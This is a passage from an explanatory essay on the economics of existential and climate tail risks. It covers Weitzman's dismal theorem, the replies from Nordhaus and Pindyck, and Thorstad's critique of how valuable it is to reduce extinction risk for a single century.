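4. Far out in that tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite.

Suppose the tail exponent is 3, so the probability falls to about an eighth each time the logarithmic loss doubles. The logarithmic loss doubles when consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level rather than a tenth, and an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. Because the larger loss is about an eighth as likely, it contributes about 12 times as much to the average value of an extra dollar. A fall to a ten-thousandth contributes about 1,250 times as much as a fall to a hundredth. More observations increase the exponent, but the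 average remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

Taken literally, the result means society should give up nearly all its present consumption to provide a little more in the future. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the difficulty with a building code. A code designed for the worst earthquake in 100 years might require houses to be 100 metres from a fault. If planning for rarer earthquakes changes the distance only slightly, officials can settle on one. In a case like Weitzman's, the recommended distance would keep growing as officials planned for rarer earthquakes, perhaps to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, and no distance would be the best.

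Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, so he sets a minimum level of consumption, based on what society would pay to avoid a small chance of its own destruction. Economists estimate the value of a human life in a similar way, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. With a γ of 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is valued at 100 times yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is valued at 1,000 times.

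The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on that minimum. Suppose consumption has a one-in-a-million chance of falling to the minimum and otherwise stays at today's level. This possibility makes a future dollar 1% more valuable if the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, but twice as valuable if the minimum is 0.1%. No one has the data to choose between those minimums.

In 2009, Weitzman guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, but his calculation shows how feedbacks can produce a fat tail. In a simple formula, doubling carbon dioxide causes warming of 1.2/(1 − g) degrees, where g measures the strength of the feedbacks. If thawing soils release enough gas to add 0.067 to g, warming that would have been 3°C becomes 3.6°C, but warming that would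 have been 10°C becomes 22.6°C.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, objects that Weitzman's utility function gives too much weight to tiny probabilities. For example, if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact is one in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept some tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive.

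He also points out that fat tails alone don't produce an infinite result. Weitzman's power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty far more likely than a power law for consumption itself would. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its former level were instead proportional to c^α, the expected value of an extra dollar would be finite as long as γ was less than α.

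To estimate α, Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of these overlapping periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He found an α of 4.2 for all the large declines, but only 2.4 for declines of more than 70%.

From a rough α of 3, Nordhaus concludes that the expected value of an extra dollar would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, a value he considers implausibly high. But 4 is the limit for expected utility, and the limit for the value of an extra dollar, which Weitzman uses, is 3. If α is only 2.4, that value is finite when γ is 2 but infinite when γ is 3. The data also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them or send aid, which would not be true in a global collapse.

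Nordhaus would also cap the possible warming at about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He bases this on ice cores covering 400,000 years, which show that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes, so Nordhaus uses it as an upper limit. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and argued that a limit on temperature doesn't usefully limit damage, because nobody knows what such extreme warming would do to people's welfare.

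Nordhaus's reply is strongest on policy. The dismal theorem gives the expected value of an extra dollar but doesn't compare courses of action. A policy's value depends on how much it changes the outcome, and that change can be small even if the danger is enormous. For example, if nobody can stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do is irrelevant to choosing a defence against smaller ones.

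*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2011) argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as losses grow. If that value has a limit, its expected value is finite however fat the tail is. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify spending more on prevention than a fat-tailed one. For example, a loss of more than two standard deviations has a 1 in 44 chance on the bell curve but a 1 in 49 chance on the fat-tailed curve used earlier. If all losses beyond that point are equally bad, the expected harm from them is greater under the bell curve.

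Weitzman (2011), in the same symposium as Pindyck's article, said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular formal version of them. The replies successfully rebut the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but they don't show that the remaining loss is small. The size of the loss from extinction depends largely on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

### What is one safer century worth?

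Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a constant population of a billion for another billion years. If each person lives 100 years, that makes 10^16 future lives. He inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would be worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad finds this misleading because the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years. After it, humanity must have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. This requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century, the value of r for which (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8. If the risk is now 1 in 6 per century, it would have to fall by a factor of about 90,000 and stay there for ten million centuries. People today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk 500 million years from now.

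Thorstad therefore asks how valuable it is to reduce the risk in one century only. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r complete centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds f centuries to that number, whatever r is. Similarly, a Russian roulette player who skips one pull of the trigger survives one extra round on average, whether the gun has six chambers or 600.

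| Constant risk per century | Expected centuries survived | Gain from halving the risk this century | Gain from halving it in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

Halving a 20% risk for one century takes far more protection than halving a 0.01% risk, yet it gains the same half-century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point gains only a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, but a whole century if it is 1%. Thorstad describes this as a "dialectical flip". People who argue that existential risk is very high usually hope to make prevention look more valuable, but if the risk stays high, their argument makes prevention look less valuable.

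High risks from other sources also reduce the value of preventing any one catastrophe. Thorstad re-examines a cost estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of the estimate, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years if there were no such catastrophe.

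If the programme works for only one century and the total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

Prevention still has value. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, halving a 1 in 6 risk would prevent about 670 million deaths on average, not counting future generations. Thorstad's argument mainly undermines the claim that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost any other good people could do.

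### What if the danger doesn't last?

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay high. A reader of Thorstad's blog imagined ten centuries with a 10% risk each, followed by centuries with a risk of one in a million. With Bostrom's population of a billion, reducing this century's risk by one part in 100 million would save about 390,000 lives on average (the reader's figure of 1.4 million is too high). If the risk stayed at 10% forever, the same reduction would save about ten lives.

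The reader gave this scenario only a 5% chance, which lowers the gain to about 19,000 lives. That is still nearly 2,000 times the gain under a permanent 10% risk. Even a modest chance that today's danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis claims, can therefore account for most of the value of prevention.

Uncertainty about a constant hazard has a similar but weaker effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year at least ten times too high. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. The expected time to extinction is then 1,000 years in the first case and 10,000 in the second, which averages 5,500. Using the average hazard instead would give only about 1,800 years. The essay also gives a 5% or 10% chance that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

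In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked for other replies. One commenter cited the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who concluded that the case for putting the distant future first may depend on debatable empirical claims or on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

In Tarsney's model of space settlement, preventing extinction does more good than a typical global health programme only if the later extinction risk stays below about 1 in 7,400 a year. Thorstad reworked the model with slower settlement and found that the risk would have to stay below about 1 in 69,000 a year.

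Thorstad said on a podcast that his critics answer each objection by conceding a few factors of ten, but that the combined concessions may be too large for their argument to hold. For example, a 5% chance of lasting safety reduces the expected benefit by a factor of 20, and a 1% chance of an enormous future population reduces it by a further factor of 100, for a combined factor of 2,000. This reduction matters a great deal if the original expected benefit was 10,000 times that of the alternatives, but hardly at all if it was 10^20 times. Neither side can measure these probabilities well enough to settle the dispute.

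Keeping the hazard low would also take the cooperation of people who aren't born yet. Thorstad notes that if one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation would bear the full burden of its own restraint, while most of the benefit would go to its descendants.

The effect of one safer century therefore depends on the chance that a later one brings permanent safety. In an earlier example, every century carried a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of permanent safety, so safety had a 37.5% chance of coming first. Halving the risk of catastrophe for this century alone would raise that chance to 40.6%, while doubling this century's chance of permanent safety would raise it to 43.8%.

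If the chance of reaching safety were only 1 in 1,000 per century, halving this century's risk would raise the chance of lasting survival by just 0.05 percentage points. The people most convinced that catastrophe is inevitable therefore have the least reason to reduce the risk temporarily for the sake of the distant future. Their best hope is to find a way to lower the risk permanently.
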